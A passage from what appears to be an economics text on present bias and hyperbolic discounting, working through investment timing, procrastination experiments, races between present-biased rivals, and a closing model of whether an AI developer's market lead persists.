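If a is 0.5 a year, someone with a b of 1 values a reward of 100 at 78 if it is six months away and at 2 if it is eight years away. Someone with a b of 0.5 values the same rewards at 61 and 14. The second person, who is less sensitive to delay, looks more impatient about the near future and more patient about the distant future, just as a hyperbolic discounter would. Ebert and Prelec found that time pressure made people less sensitive to delay, while asking them to consider the delay carefully made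 them more sensitive to it. Similar methods had little effect on how people treated amounts of money.

### Changing preferences or present bias?

Most experimenters ask all their questions in one session. They compare a choice between today and next month with one between next month and the month after, and infer that people who are patient only in the second choice will become impatient when next month arrives. Yoram Halevy pointed out in 2015 that this inference assumes people would answer the same question the same way on different dates. If their patience changes for some other reason, they may abandon a plan without being present-biased.

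Wiegand and two colleagues tested this in a chapter of his dissertation, *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time* (2026), using seven surveys over twelve weeks. Students at the University of Oregon chose between tickets for an earlier and a later draw, each with a $300 prize. Among the 79 who completed every survey, β was about 0.97, close to the average for money in Imai and colleagues' data.

However, the students became less patient as the study went on. The annual discount rate implied by their choices between a draw today and one in eight weeks rose from 23% in the first survey to 48% in the last. This drift explained 72% of the students' inconsistency over time. An experimenter who only compared their plans with their later choices would have mistaken much of the drift for present bias.

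The drift may be specific to these students or caused by asking them the same questions repeatedly, and Wiegand and his colleagues do not expect it to continue indefinitely. It also concerns chances of winning money, so it does not show that the larger bias about work is also drift. Augenblick and colleagues' results on commitment are some evidence that it is not, because the students whose plans shifted seem to have expected the shift.

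### Good reasons for a falling rate

A falling discount rate can also be a sensible response to risk. The biologist Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that someone with no impatience may discount hyperbolically if a reward might disappear and they do not know its hazard rate. Suppose they think the hazard rate averages 10% a day, with higher rates exponentially less likely. The chance that the reward will still be there after t days is then 1 / (1 + 0.1t), the hyperbola from the beginning of this section. The discount rate falls because a reward that has lasted for a month probably has a low hazard rate.

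This explains why people might choose 100 today over 130 in five days but prefer the 130 when both are delayed by a month. It does not explain why they would change their minds about the same two rewards as the month passes. After thirty days in which neither reward has disappeared, they should have lowered their estimate of the hazard rate from 10% to 2.5% a day. The 130 is then worth 116, which is more than the 100 they could take immediately, so they should still wait for it. They would switch only if they ignored what they had learned or treated the offer as new.

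Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin made a related argument in 2005, based on uncertainty about when rewards will arrive. They suggested that evolution may have given people and animals preferences that suit typical situations, including greater impatience as a reward comes near. Such preferences could mislead someone in an unusual situation, such as a choice between two guaranteed payments.

Over decades, uncertainty about interest rates has a similar effect. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that planners should average the present values of a distant benefit under each possible interest rate, instead of averaging the rates themselves. Suppose the rate will be either 1% or 7% a year for ever, with equal probability. A payment of 100 in one year is worth 99.0 or 93.5 today, an average of 96.2, which corresponds to a rate of 3.9%. A payment of 100 in a century is worth 37.0 or 0.1, an average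 of 18.5, which corresponds to a rate of 1.7%, because the high-interest case adds almost nothing to the average. This is a good reason to use lower rates for the distant future, but it cannot explain an annual rate of 345% over one month.

People may also value certainty for its own sake. Augenblick and colleagues describe an experiment in which people preferred a certain payment now to a later one that had an 80% chance of arriving. When the chances were 50% for the sooner payment and 40% for the later one, people became more willing to wait, even though the later payment was still four-fifths as likely as the sooner one. A preference for certainty can therefore look like a preference for the present, because usually only the present is certain.

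### When it is fair to speak of a bias

A discount rate that falls with delay is therefore not a mistake in itself. On Callender's permissive view, it need not be a mistake even when risk and interest do not explain it. The case for bias is stronger when people make a plan, learn nothing new, and abandon the plan as soon as it requires effort or sacrifice.

O'Donoghue and Rabin propose judging such choices by the person's long-run preferences, meaning what they would want if β were 1. They note that this standard often agrees with a more cautious one that considers what the person wants at every point in time. The long-run standard also covers naive people, who never ask for help keeping to a plan because they do not expect to break it.

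The standard is harder to apply if preferences drift. Someone who has become less patient about everything has no obvious reason to follow a plan made twelve weeks earlier, and Wiegand warns that holding such people to their plans may make them worse off. To identify a bias, a researcher has to show that the person would make the same plan again for a later date. A student who puts off today's Greek transcription and still intends to do a full share next week meets that test. By this standard, there is fairly good evidence that individuals have a modest bias towards postponing unpleasant work, with a β of about 0.9, and little evidence that they have a bias about money. Organisations may discount differently.

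## Does hyperbolic discounting make a lone investor hurry or wait?

Even without a rival, a present-biased investor can wait too long or move too soon. The investor tends to put off a project that costs money up front and brings returns later, because it looks worse as the start date approaches. A launch that brings immediate returns and causes trouble later looks better as it approaches, so the investor tends to rush it.

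### Four Saturdays at the cinema

O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), show both mistakes with a person who goes to the cinema every Saturday. The next four films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to this person, whose β is 0.5 and who does not otherwise discount the future. In one example, the person must miss one of the films to write a report due within four weeks. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever they write it. In the other example, the person has one free ticket and no money for a second.

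| | Writes the report in | Uses the ticket in |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased person | week 1 | week 4 |
| Naive person | week 4 | week 3 |
| Sophisticated person | week 2 | week 1 |

An unbiased person misses the worst film to write the report and saves the ticket for the best one. A naive person compares missing a 3 today with missing a 5 next week. The 5 counts as only 2.5, so they put the report off. They put it off again in week 2, when the 8 counts as 4, and in week 3, when the 13 counts as 6.5, and end up missing the best film. A sophisticated person knows in week 2 that they would put the report off in week 3. Waiting would therefore mean missing the 13, which counts as 6.5, so they write the report in week 2 and miss the 5.

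With the ticket, foresight leads to a worse result. The naive person skips the first two films because they expect to see the last one, but gives in and goes in week 3. The sophisticated person knows they would give in then. In week 2, they would take the 5, because the 8 from waiting until week 3 counts as only 4. In week 1, they take the 3, because that 5 counts as only 2.5.

Sophisticated people therefore act sooner than naive ones in both stories, which helps when they are tempted to delay and hurts when they are tempted to hurry. They can even do an unpleasant task too early. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a person with the same β must write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday, and will miss sport they value at 3, 8 or 13 respectively. The paper will be worth 12 if they write it on Friday and 18 if they write it later. Saturday is best, but a sophisticated person foresees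 that on Saturday they would put it off until Sunday, so they write a worse paper on Friday.

A β of 0.5 is far below experimental estimates, but a mild bias can also cause large losses if it acts repeatedly. Suppose β is 0.9 and the cost of a task rises by 10% a week until a deadline ten weeks away. Doing the task now costs 100, and next week's 110 counts as 99, so a naive person waits. They do the same every week until the deadline, when the task costs 259. A sophisticated person never waits more than a week, because a cost of 121 in two weeks counts as 109, more than the 100 it costs now.

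If a reward grows by 10% a week instead, the naive person holds out until the ninth week and takes 236. The sophisticated person expects to give in next week and values next week's 110 at 99, so they take 100 at once. O'Donoghue and Rabin found more generally that a small bias can do severe harm only to naive people when costs come first, and only to sophisticated people when rewards come first.

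### Why an unbiased investor waits

The people in these examples know what will happen each week, but investors usually don't. Suppose a developer can put up a building for 100 and sell it at once for 120. In a year the price will be 150 or 90, with equal probability. Building now earns 20. A developer who waits will build only if the price has risen, earning 50 half of the time. At a discount rate of 5%, that is worth 23.8 today. The developer should wait, even though the project is already profitable, because waiting avoids the case in which the building would lose money. Economists call the right to invest later a real option, and the extra 3.8 is the value of waiting.

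Present bias reduces this value. If β is 0.8, next year's 23.8 is worth about 19 to the developer today, so the developer builds now to get 20. Building gives an immediate reward, like the cinema ticket, because the developer pays the cost and receives the sale price at the same time.

### Competing with one's future selves

Grenadier and Wang (2006), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, worked out how far the bias brings an investment forward. In their model the value of a project moves randomly and continuously, and an entrepreneur may invest at any time by paying a fixed cost. An unbiased entrepreneur should invest when the value reaches

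trigger = cost × m / (m − 1)

where m is the positive solution of

½σ²m(m − 1) + αm = ρ

Here ρ is the discount rate, α is the average growth of the project's value and σ is its volatility, or how widely that value swings in a year. With a cost of 100, a discount rate of 5%, no average growth and a volatility of 40%, m is 1.435 and the trigger is 330, so the entrepreneur waits until the project is worth 3.3 times its cost.

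Grenadier and Wang then treat the entrepreneur as a series of selves. A new self replaces the present one at a random time, with hazard rate λ. The present self counts in full any profit it collects, but only β times the profit a later self collects. Suppose β is 0.9 and λ is 0.33 a year, so each self lasts about three years on average.

A naive entrepreneur believes that later selves will wait for 330. But the present self values profit a tenth less if a later self collects it, so it settles for 280. The next self makes the same wrong forecast.

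To see what a sophisticated entrepreneur does, suppose first that the number of selves is limited and start with the last one. It has no successor to worry about, so it waits for 330. The self before it invests at 280, like the naive entrepreneur, except that its forecast is right. The self before that knows its successor will invest at 280, which is too early from its own point of view. Waiting is therefore worth less to it, and it invests earlier still. With an endless series of selves, the trigger settles at 277. The formula for the trigger stays the same, but m becomes a weighted average,

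m = βm₁ + (1 − β)m₂

where m₁ is the unbiased entrepreneur's 1.435, and m₂ is what m would be at a discount rate of ρ + λ, here 2.736.

The effect depends heavily on how long the present lasts. In one of Grenadier and Wang's examples, with a volatility of 35%, each self lasts about ten weeks. With a β of 0.9, the trigger falls from 288 for an unbiased entrepreneur to 208 for a naive one and 175 for a sophisticated one. Even a β of 0.97, close to what experimenters have measured for money, would lower the sophisticated entrepreneur's trigger to 229. If each self lasted a day, a β of 0.9 would lower it to 112, leaving almost no margin for bad luck. Experiments suggest that people may treat only the next few hours as "now". If they do, either real entrepreneurs discard nearly all the value of waiting or a brief present affects large decisions less than the model predicts.

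### Why a stream of income reverses the result

So far the entrepreneur has sold the project at once for a lump sum. Suppose instead that the developer keeps the building and lives on the rent. An unbiased developer does not care about the difference, since rents with a present value of 330 are as good as a sale for 330. A present-biased developer does care, because the present self counts in full only the rent that arrives before the next self takes over. The rest counts at β. The value of the rents to the present self is therefore the unbiased value multiplied by

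(ρ + βλ − α) / (ρ + λ − α)

which is 0.91 with the numbers above. Rents worth 330 to an unbiased developer are worth about 301 to a biased one, who still has to pay the full 100 to build.

| | Trigger if the developer sells at once | Trigger if the developer keeps the income |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 330 | 330 |
| Naive | 280 | 382 |
| Sophisticated | 277 | 377 |

Present bias now has two opposite effects. It still makes the option to wait less valuable, which is a reason to build sooner, but it also makes the finished building less valuable, which is a reason to hold out for higher rents. Grenadier and Wang proved that the second effect is stronger when the income lasts forever. Like the person with a report to write, the developer is tempted to leave the task to a later self, because building costs money now and brings in most of its income later. Sophisticated developers again build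 before naive ones, but here that brings them closer to what an unbiased developer would do.

Grenadier and Wang also considered income that stops after a fixed time. A sophisticated entrepreneur invests too early if the income lasts less than a certain time and too late if it lasts longer. If it lasts exactly that long, the two effects cancel.

Grenadier and Wang suggest that this may help explain why American developers who build offices to sell have a reputation for building too many, and that those who build to let should be more cautious. This is a conjecture, since Grenadier and Wang did not measure any developer's discounting. Developers who fear that a rival will build first would also build early.

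Part of the delay in the income case comes from greater overall impatience, not from changing preferences. A present-biased person gives the future less total weight than an unbiased person with the same long-run discount rate, and anyone who discounts future income more heavily will want more of it before paying for a project. Kijima and Tian (2013) separate the two effects in *Investment and Capital Structure Decisions under Time-Inconsistent Preferences*. In their example, a project costs 200, the long-run discount rate is 6% and β is 0.3, a very strong bias. An unbiased entrepreneur invests when the project earns 27 a year, and a sophisticated present-biased one waits until it earns 77. An unbiased entrepreneur with a constant rate of about 15%, who values a steady income as much as the biased one does, invests at 53. So about half of the delay comes from greater overall impatience and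 the rest from how that impatience is spread over time. The haste in the lump-sum case remains after the same correction.

### Can the investor borrow instead?

Schosser (2016), in *Time (in)consistency and real options*, objects that present bias should rarely affect when people invest, because they can use the capital market to get money sooner. The developer with a β of 0.8 built immediately because 20 now seemed better than 23.8 next year. But if an unbiased buyer would pay 23 today for the right to build, the developer should sell the right and spend the 23. The developer could also get money now by borrowing against the project.

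Schosser checked this in a model with two possible investment dates. β doesn't affect the decision when investors can borrow and lend at a safe rate, whether or not they dislike risk, or when traded assets can reproduce the project's payoff. Present bias matters only when investors have no access to a capital market, and then it makes them invest earlier if it is strong enough. In Schosser's main example, a cautious investor can take a profit of 25 now or wait for a 75% chance of 56. An unbiased investor values waiting at 33, one with a β of 0.9 values it at 28, and only an investor with a β below about 0.82 takes the 25. If the project's value moves in larger steps, a β of 0.9 is enough to make the investor invest now. Schosser concludes that people who invest inconsistently may be making a more basic mistake, such as ignoring the chance to borrow.

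Grenadier and Wang anticipated much of this by assuming that the entrepreneur cannot sell the project. It may depend on the entrepreneur's own skills and be worth little to anyone else, or buyers may suspect a bad project and offer too little because they cannot check what the entrepreneur knows about it. Lenders have the same reason to be suspicious. An entrepreneur who is short of cash and cannot borrow has to invest before spending any of the profit. Schosser's argument and Grenadier and Wang's model therefore apply to different people. Present bias could easily affect a founder with a half-proven idea and no savings, but it should matter much less to a listed company that can raise money at any time.

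### Do organisations put things off?

Grenadier and Wang think that entrepreneurs are more prone to present bias than large firms, whose professional managers and procedures may correct for it. They note that little research exists on the question. An organisation's work still depends on individuals, and some of the most detailed evidence of their present bias comes from the United States patent office. Its examiners must review a certain number of applications every two weeks and are largely free to choose their hours.

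Nakajima, Sasaki and Tamura (2020), in *Examining Patent Examiners*, studied 710 examiners in biotechnology and organic chemistry between 2001 and 2009. The examiners issued about half of their first decisions on the last day of each two-week period. First decisions at the end of a period were about 1.5 times as likely to be faulty as those at the beginning. An examiner has to correct a faulty decision in another round of review and gets no credit for that round.

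Late work alone does not prove present bias, because waiting can be useful, as it was for the developer. Nakajima and colleagues therefore looked at periods shortened by a public holiday. Losing a day should harm the work of examiners who spread their effort evenly, but make little difference to those who would have wasted it. The examiners who made the most faulty decisions were the least affected by holidays. This is hard to explain by lack of ability, since a less able examiner should suffer more from losing a day.

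They then estimated β for each examiner and found that more than half had a β below 1. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because errors in the estimates could put about half of the examiners below 1 even if every true β were exactly 1. The estimates also assume that all examiners are naive. The holiday pattern is better evidence, but it comes from comparing examiners' results with the office's quota rather than with the examiners' own plans, which nobody recorded.

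*Procrastination in the Workplace* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2016) found that signs of procrastination among patent examiners jumped as soon as they began to work from home. It estimated that procrastination might account for nearly a sixth of the yearly growth in the patent office's backlog. The jump could reflect poor self-control, or it could mean that examiners preferred to do less when nobody was watching.

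In 2011 the office added bonuses that depended on how many days examiners took over their reviews. *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2024) finds that the share of first reviews finished on the last day promptly fell by about half. Signs of rushed rejections at the deadline, which examiners had apparently used to buy time for a proper review later, almost disappeared. Decisions also became faster on average, with no loss of accuracy compared with European decisions on the same inventions. The reform shows that modest daily rewards can remove a delay, but it does not measure β, because an unbiased examiner who previously had little reason to finish early would also respond to the bonuses.

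### Short-sighted firms and long research

Evidence about whole firms is harder to interpret. *Speaking of the Short-Term* (François Brochet, Maria Loumioti and George Serafeim, 2015) measured short-sightedness from the words executives use in conference calls with investors. Executives who emphasised the short term tended to face more pressure from the capital market and to have stronger short-term incentives in their pay. This points to incentives rather than present bias. Accounting rules usually deduct research spending from profit immediately, so a perfectly patient manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit has a reason to cut research. Even if short-term language predicted low research spending, that would not show that anyone's preferences had changed over time.

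Cancer research gives a clearer picture of how firms treat long projects. Cancer drug trials often have to continue until researchers can see whether patients live longer, so trials for advanced cancers are short, while trials of treatments for early cancers, or of ways to prevent cancer, can take many years. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams, 2015) found that private firms invest much less in the long trials, and that the difference is smaller for public funding. Firms invested more where regulators accepted a sign of success that appeared earlier than survival.

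Firms may avoid long drug trials because they are impatient, but the patent system would discourage long trials even if firms were perfectly patient. Firms usually apply for a patent before trials begin, and it lasts twenty years from the application. If a drug earns 10 a year under patent, one that takes five years to reach the market earns 150, and one that takes fifteen earns 50. A firm with a constant discount rate would prefer the first drug even more strongly, and would never change its mind. To find present bias, a researcher would need to see firms approve long trials for a later year and then drop them when the first bills arrived, despite having learned nothing new.

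## What happens when present-biased rivals race each other?

A present-biased investor with no rival puts off work when the costs come first and rushes a launch when the payoff comes first. In *On Rush and Procrastination*, a 1999 working paper published in a journal in 2001, Brocas and Carrillo found that competition for a single project can reduce both the delay and the haste, though one might expect a rival to make the haste worse.

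### The odds that a lone procrastinator acts

Brocas and Carrillo's procrastinator is sophisticated and has no deadline for a task that costs c immediately and brings a benefit b one period later. Each period of delay multiplies a payoff by the discount factor d, and any future payoff is also multiplied once by β. Suppose β = 0.7, d = 0.95, c = 5 and b = 10.

Doing the task now is worth 0.7 × 0.95 × 10 − 5 = 1.65. Doing it next period is worth 2.99 in today's eyes, because the cost then counts at a discount too. The person therefore wants to do the task, but not yet. If they were sure of doing it next period, they would wait, and next period they would want to wait again. If they were sure of never doing it, they would do it now. A sophisticated person who behaves the same way in every period must therefore act with some chance p, just high enough to make waiting as attractive as acting:

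βdb − c = βd(db − c) × p / (1 − d(1 − p))

The left side is the value of acting now. On the right, the fraction adds up the chances of acting next period, the period after that and so on, each discounted for the extra delay. Solving for p gives

p = (1 − d) / (d(1 − β)) × (βdb/c − 1)

With these numbers, p is 5.8%, so the person takes about 17 periods on average to do something that an unbiased person would do at once. A fully naive person would always expect to do it next period and would never do it.

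Higher stakes make the delay longer. If the cost is 50 and the benefit 77.7, acting now is still worth 1.65, but p falls to 0.58%. By the long-run standard, the task is worth about five times as much as before, yet the delay is ten times as long. Brocas and Carrillo conclude that procrastination also affects important decisions. Their calculation assumes that β is the same for large and small stakes, which may not be true of firms that review large projects more carefully.

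### How a rival ends the delay

Suppose two such people can each do the task, but only the first to act gets the benefit. The other gets nothing and incurs no cost. If both act in the same period, each gets the full benefit.

Each person now risks losing the benefit by waiting. If the rival has a 5.8% chance of acting each period, waiting is as good as acting only if the person's own later selves have a 12.9% chance of acting. If the rival's chance is also 12.9%, the later selves' chance must be 22.9%. Repeating this step raises the required chance to 40% and then 84%, after which no chance is high enough to justify waiting. Both people therefore act in the first period.

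When the task's cost exceeds about 5.6, rivals face a coordination problem, in which each is willing to wait if the other waits. At a cost of 6, a person working alone has a 1.9% chance of acting in each period. Two rivals may both act immediately, or each may have a 3.1% chance of acting in each period. Both outcomes are worth the same to each rival as working alone, so competition speeds up the task without making anyone worse off.

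As in the patent race, a rival's hazard rate reduces value just as extra impatience would. Here, though, the extra impatience helps, because a procrastinator is too tempted to do the task a little later and the rival makes waiting less attractive.

The result depends partly on what happens in a tie. If people who acted together had to split the benefit, each would pay 5 for a share worth 3.3 today, so neither would be certain to act. Each would act with a probability of about 21% per period, still nearly four times as often as someone alone. The assumption that the loser pays nothing matters more. In most research races the loser has already paid for years of work, so a rival who ends the delay may also cause waste.

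Partners have the opposite effect on each other. Suppose two people each have to pay 5 for their own half of a project, and both get 10 once both halves are done. Whoever goes first has to wait for the other, who procrastinates and has only a 5.8% chance of acting in each period. Because of this wait, the benefit is worth only 3.5 to the first person, less than the 5 they pay. In the only stable outcome in which both behave alike, neither ever starts. Brocas and Carrillo therefore warn regulators that joint research projects may slow firms down.

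### Letting the rival rush

The more surprising half of their argument concerns launches that bring income first and costs later. Suppose a launch brings in 10 now and costs 20 next period, with the same β and d. Launching now is worth 10 − 0.7 × 0.95 × 20 = −3.3, a loss even to a present-biased firm. But if the firm expects to launch next period anyway, that later launch is worth −6.0 today, so it does better to launch now and get the income early. A firm that expects to give in later therefore launches now, while one that expects to hold back never launches, so either expectation is self-fulfilling.

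In Brocas and Carrillo's own model, the later cost varies from period to period, and a firm can wait until it is low. The model has the same two possible outcomes, and the patient one is better for the firm at every date.

Suppose next that only one of two firms can launch. A firm that distrusts itself can hope that its rival launches first, which would remove the temptation at no cost. If the rival has more than a 45% chance of launching this period, the firm does better to wait than to launch. It cannot be an equilibrium for both firms to be certain to launch, because each would rather wait. In equilibrium, either neither firm launches, or one does and the other is relieved. Brocas and Carrillo compare the relieved firm to a shopper who is tempted by the last new car at the dealer's and is better off when somebody else buys it.

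Competition helps only firms that would otherwise launch at a loss. A firm that would have waited until the cost was low launches sooner and earns less, because its rival might take the project first, as in ordinary preemption. Brocas and Carrillo therefore find that competition makes firms less likely to rush into losses, but also less likely to make large profits.

### When everyone pays for the rush

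A firm gains from letting its rival rush only if the later cost falls on whoever launches. The cost may instead fall on everyone, as when one company's unsafe product leads a regulator to close the whole market. Brocas and Carrillo do not analyse that case, so any conclusion about it is inferred from the example.

Suppose the first launch costs both firms 20 next period, however many firms launch, and the rival is about to launch.

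| | Only a firm that launches pays | Both firms pay |
|---|---|---|
| The firm waits | 0 | −13.3 |
| The firm launches too | −3.3 | −3.3 |

Waiting was the better choice when only the launcher bore the harm, but it is much worse when both firms bear it. A firm that waits still suffers the whole harm and gives up the gain of 10. Even a firm that would bear only a quarter of the harm by waiting has no reason to let its rival rush.

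A present-biased firm that would otherwise never launch will launch now if there is even a 1.6% chance per period that its rival will, so the threat does not have to be immediate. An unbiased firm would also launch, but only if the chance was above 4.3%. Both firms are still better off if neither launches. Each will hold back if it is confident that the other will, but this now requires a firm to trust its rival as well as itself.

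### Rivals who overestimate themselves

The competitors in Brocas and Carrillo's model know they are present-biased. *Competition Alleviates Present Bias in Task Completion* (Saraf, Karlin and Morgenstern, 2020) studies naive competitors, who don't know this about themselves, and finds that a very small prize for finishing first can be enough to reduce the harm from their bias. One of its examples is two companies entering the same market, whose shareholders care too much about immediate profits.

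In the earlier example, a task costs 100 now and 10% more each week until a deadline ten weeks away. A naive person with a β of 0.9 waits every week and ends up paying 259. Suppose two such people each have their own copy of the task, and whoever finishes first wins a prize, which they split if they tie. If the rival finishes now, waiting appears to save 1 after discounting but forfeits half the prize. A prize of 2.3 is therefore enough to keep both from waiting, which would have cost each of them an extra 159.

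But a prize that small does not guarantee the good outcome. If each rival expects the other to wait until the deadline, a naive person sees no need to hurry, because they think they can finish next week and still win. Only a prize above about 5.2 rules out this delay.

*Competition among procrastinators* (Sogo, 2019) shows that competition can also cause delay. Suppose several workers can each do a task in any of three periods, at a cost of 1.5, for a reward of 10 one period later. Once anyone does the task, the manager withdraws the reward for later periods, but everyone who acts in that period gets it in full. With a β of 0.7 and a discount factor of 0.95, a worker in period 1 values the options as follows.

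| When the worker acts | Value in period 1 |
|---|---|
| Period 1 | 5.15 |
| Period 2 | 5.32 |
| Period 3 | 5.05 |

Everybody would like to wait exactly one period. A worker who is roughly aware of their own present bias foresees that in period 2 they would want to wait again. They are therefore choosing between acting in period 1 and acting in period 3, so they act in period 1.

Adding one very naive worker, who thinks their β will be 0.9 from next period on, delays the group's finish from period 1 to period 3. At a β of 0.9, the worker's best choice would be to act in period 2, so everyone expects them to act then. The others would have to act in period 2 as well to avoid losing the reward. Waiting one period therefore looks safe, and they all wait. When period 2 comes, the naive worker's β is still 0.7, and everyone puts the task off again until period 3.

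Sogo's result depends on the workers coordinating to wait, because if anyone acts in period 1, the rest should too. Sogo defends this assumption by citing research on similar games, in which communication helped players settle on the outcome that was best for all of them. The result also depends on paying every worker who ties. If only one could win, at least one worker would act in period 1, though others might give up. Naive optimism about next month is therefore less likely to produce a shared delay in a winner-takes-all race than in a contest where several can succeed together.

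Sogo also suggests the unusual remedy of forbidding work in period 2. Workers would then compare 5.15 now with 5.05 later and act immediately.

### Procrastinators who like company

Some people want to act when others do, even though there is no prize for being first. *Doing It When Others Do* (Cerrone, 2021) models two sophisticated people who each have a task that gets harder with delay and is less unpleasant if they work at the same time. Suppose the unpleasantness of working alone is 100 in period 1, 120 in period 2 and 160 in period 3, and working together reduces it by 15%. Alice has a β of 0.5 and Bob has a β of 0.8.

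Alone, Alice would wait until period 3 and Bob until period 2. With Alice around, Bob knows that in period 2 he would be tempted to wait and join her, because working with her in period 3 would then count as only 109, compared with 120 for working immediately. He would rather work in period 1, which counts as 100, than face that temptation, so he finishes one period earlier than he would alone.

Company can also hurt people who would not otherwise procrastinate. Two people with a β of 0.9 would each do this task in period 1 if they worked alone. But if each expects the other to work in period 2, each sees a cost of 92 from waiting to work together and 100 from working alone now. Both may therefore wait, and each then bears a cost of 102 for a task they could have done together in period 1 for 85. The effect of company depends on who is paired with whom, and Cerrone found that people who choose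 their own partners may not form the pairs that reduce delay the most.

A firm may launch when its competitors do because, for instance, a new kind of product is easier to explain to customers when others are selling it too. This would look like a race from outside, but none of the firms would mind being second.

### A leader who starts late

Real rivals differ in how patient they are. Nishihara (2020), in *Preemptive competition between two firms with different discount rates*, compares two firms with the same costs of entering a market and constant discount rates of 7% and 8% a year. In the main example, the patient firm enters first, when a single firm could earn 0.71 a year in the market, and the impatient firm waits until a single firm could earn 2.15. The patient firm values entry more because the costs come now and the revenue comes later. Without a rival it would have waited until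 it could earn 0.95 a year, but it enters earlier to stop the other firm from getting in first. Impatience therefore does not help a firm enter first when costs come before revenue, unless the patient firm has higher costs.

*Chasing Contests* (Chen and Liu, 2024) models a race in which each of two contestants needs two breakthroughs before a deadline to win a prize. The leader starts with one breakthrough but is present-biased, weighting everything beyond the present instant by β, while the chaser starts with none and is patient. Breakthroughs arrive at a constant hazard rate λ while a contestant is working, and work costs c a year. A contestant who stops cannot start again.

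With a prize of V, the leader's tendency to delay depends on

s = (βλV − c) / (β(λV − c))

which is 1 for an unbiased leader and lower for a more biased one. A leader with no competitor starts working only when the time left is

ln(1 / (1 − s)) / λ

An unbiased leader starts at once, while a present-biased leader always prefers to start a little later, until the deadline is so close that more delay is too risky.

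Suppose a breakthrough takes a year of work on average, work costs 30 a year, the prize is 100 and the deadline is three years away. If β is 0.4, a very strong present bias, then s is 0.36 and a leader with no competitor does no work until 5.3 months before the deadline. The chaser, who needs two breakthroughs, starts immediately and gives up if it still has none when getting both in time becomes too unlikely. What the leader and the chaser do depends on whether the organiser announces the chaser's first breakthrough.

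| Months before the deadline | Progress announced | Progress hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chaser gives up if still without a breakthrough | 8.9 | 8.7 |
| Leader starts | 7.5 if the chaser has a breakthrough, 5.3 if not | 7.1 |

When the chaser announces a breakthrough, the leader starts earlier, but silence reassures the leader that there is still time. If progress is hidden, the leader has to allow for a breakthrough that may already have happened, and starts at a time between these two cases. The chaser also keeps trying slightly longer, because a success will not prompt the leader to start. In this example, announcements bring the leader's start forward very slightly on average, to 7.3 months before the deadline. When there is little time to begin with, announcing progress can instead make a mildly biased leader start later.

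The leader's head start helps surprisingly little here. In the version with announcements, the chaser has about a 69% chance of finishing both steps before the leader begins. But this result depends on the extreme β. With a β of 0.9, close to the estimates for work, the leader would want to start once about three years remained, which in this contest means immediately.

A late start is also weak evidence of present bias. Chen and Liu show that even contestants with constant discount rates may start late if the organiser pays the prize only at the deadline, and they note that an experienced firm may start late because it has more urgent projects. Without a deadline, the pattern of starting late and then working to the end disappears.

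### When present bias matters in a race

The β formula multiplies every future payoff by the same factor, β. When a firm chooses between launching in 24 months and in 25, β cancels, and the firm makes the same choice as an unbiased one. Present bias can therefore change a race only when one of the options has consequences now, as when a product is ready to launch or a firm has to pay for careful work today.

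Suppose a firm can launch a finished product now and earn 60, or test it for another month and then earn 70. With probability q, a rival launches during that month and the firm earns nothing. Apart from the present-bias factor β, the firm does not discount.

| | Value of launching at once | Value of testing first |
|---|---|---|
| Six months earlier | β × 60 | β × 70(1 − q) |
| On the day | 60 | β × 70(1 − q) |

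Six months before the test date, the firm plans to run the test if q is below 14%. On the day, with a present-bias factor β of 0.9, it runs the test only if q is below 5%. If q is 10%, the firm schedules the test and then cancels it.

On the day of the test, a β of 0.9 has the same effect as an extra one-in-ten chance of losing to the rival. The firm's earlier plan distinguishes the two causes. Fear of a rival would already have shortened the test in the plan, whereas present bias leaves the plan unchanged but leads the firm to depart from it. A firm that cancels a scheduled test without learning anything new about its rivals is probably present-biased. A firm that never scheduled the test is more likely to be worried about its place in the race, or to think the test is not worth doing.

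Present-biased firms may put off careful work for the same reason. Suppose a safety check costs 10 this week and saves 10.8 next month. With a β of 0.9, the saving counts as 9.7 today, so the firm skips the check. The firm plans to do the check next week instead, because from today's perspective that cost is also discounted, to 9. In a race, such a firm may work slowly on tedious tasks for months and then rush when the launch is near.

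These effects depend on how long the present lasts. If only the next few hours count as the present, and a launch takes several weeks to approve and prepare, both its rewards and its costs lie in the future when the firm decides, so β cancels again. The bias would then matter mainly because many people each put off a little of today's work.

Under the other version of hyperbolic discounting, with its factor k, the discount rate keeps rising as the reward gets closer, not just at the last moment. Each month of delay therefore seems worse than the one before, even if there is no rival. In the step-by-step races, level competitors also speed up near the finish, because a small lead then decides who gets the prize. A firm that speeds up in the last months may be doing so for either reason.

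## Does a lead in AI last?

How much an AI developer loses by coming second depends on how long the winner stays ahead. Suppose leading the market brings in an extra 100 a year. At a discount rate of 5%, that income is worth about 13 today if the lead lasts seven weeks, and 2,000 if it lasts forever.

Technology leads have tended to be short, because rivals copy the leader's methods, hire its engineers and raise money to catch up. In the essay *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Tobias Sytsma of the research organisation RAND notes that Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors both eroded. AI seemed to follow the same pattern in January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1. The model appeared to match the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, even though the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China.

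A lead in AI may last because progress can make further progress easier. A developer can use its best model to do research on the next one. More customers provide more data, which improves the product and attracts more customers. More revenue also pays for more computing power.

### When a lead feeds itself

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the full report behind the essay, models two economies, a leader and a follower, in which AI can do any work that people can do. The leader's AI is better, and the leader uses it more widely. Feedback widens these gaps while copying narrows them. If there is plenty of hardware to run the AI on, the gaps change each year as follows:

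change in quality gap = w × deployment gap − a × quality gap

change in deployment gap = u × quality gap − b × deployment gap

The deployment gap is the difference in how widely the two economies use AI. The factor w measures how much an economy learns from wider use, and u measures how much better AI widens its use. The rates at which the two leads would decay by themselves are a and b. Both gaps keep widening when

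w × u > a × b

so a lead feeds itself when the loop between deployment and learning is stronger than the decay.

Suppose the leader starts 1.5 times ahead in both quality and deployment, and both leads decay at 20% a year, so a × b is 0.04. If w and u are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, and the leader is only 1.2 times ahead after seven years. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09, and the leader is 2.3 times ahead after seven years and 5 times ahead after fourteen.

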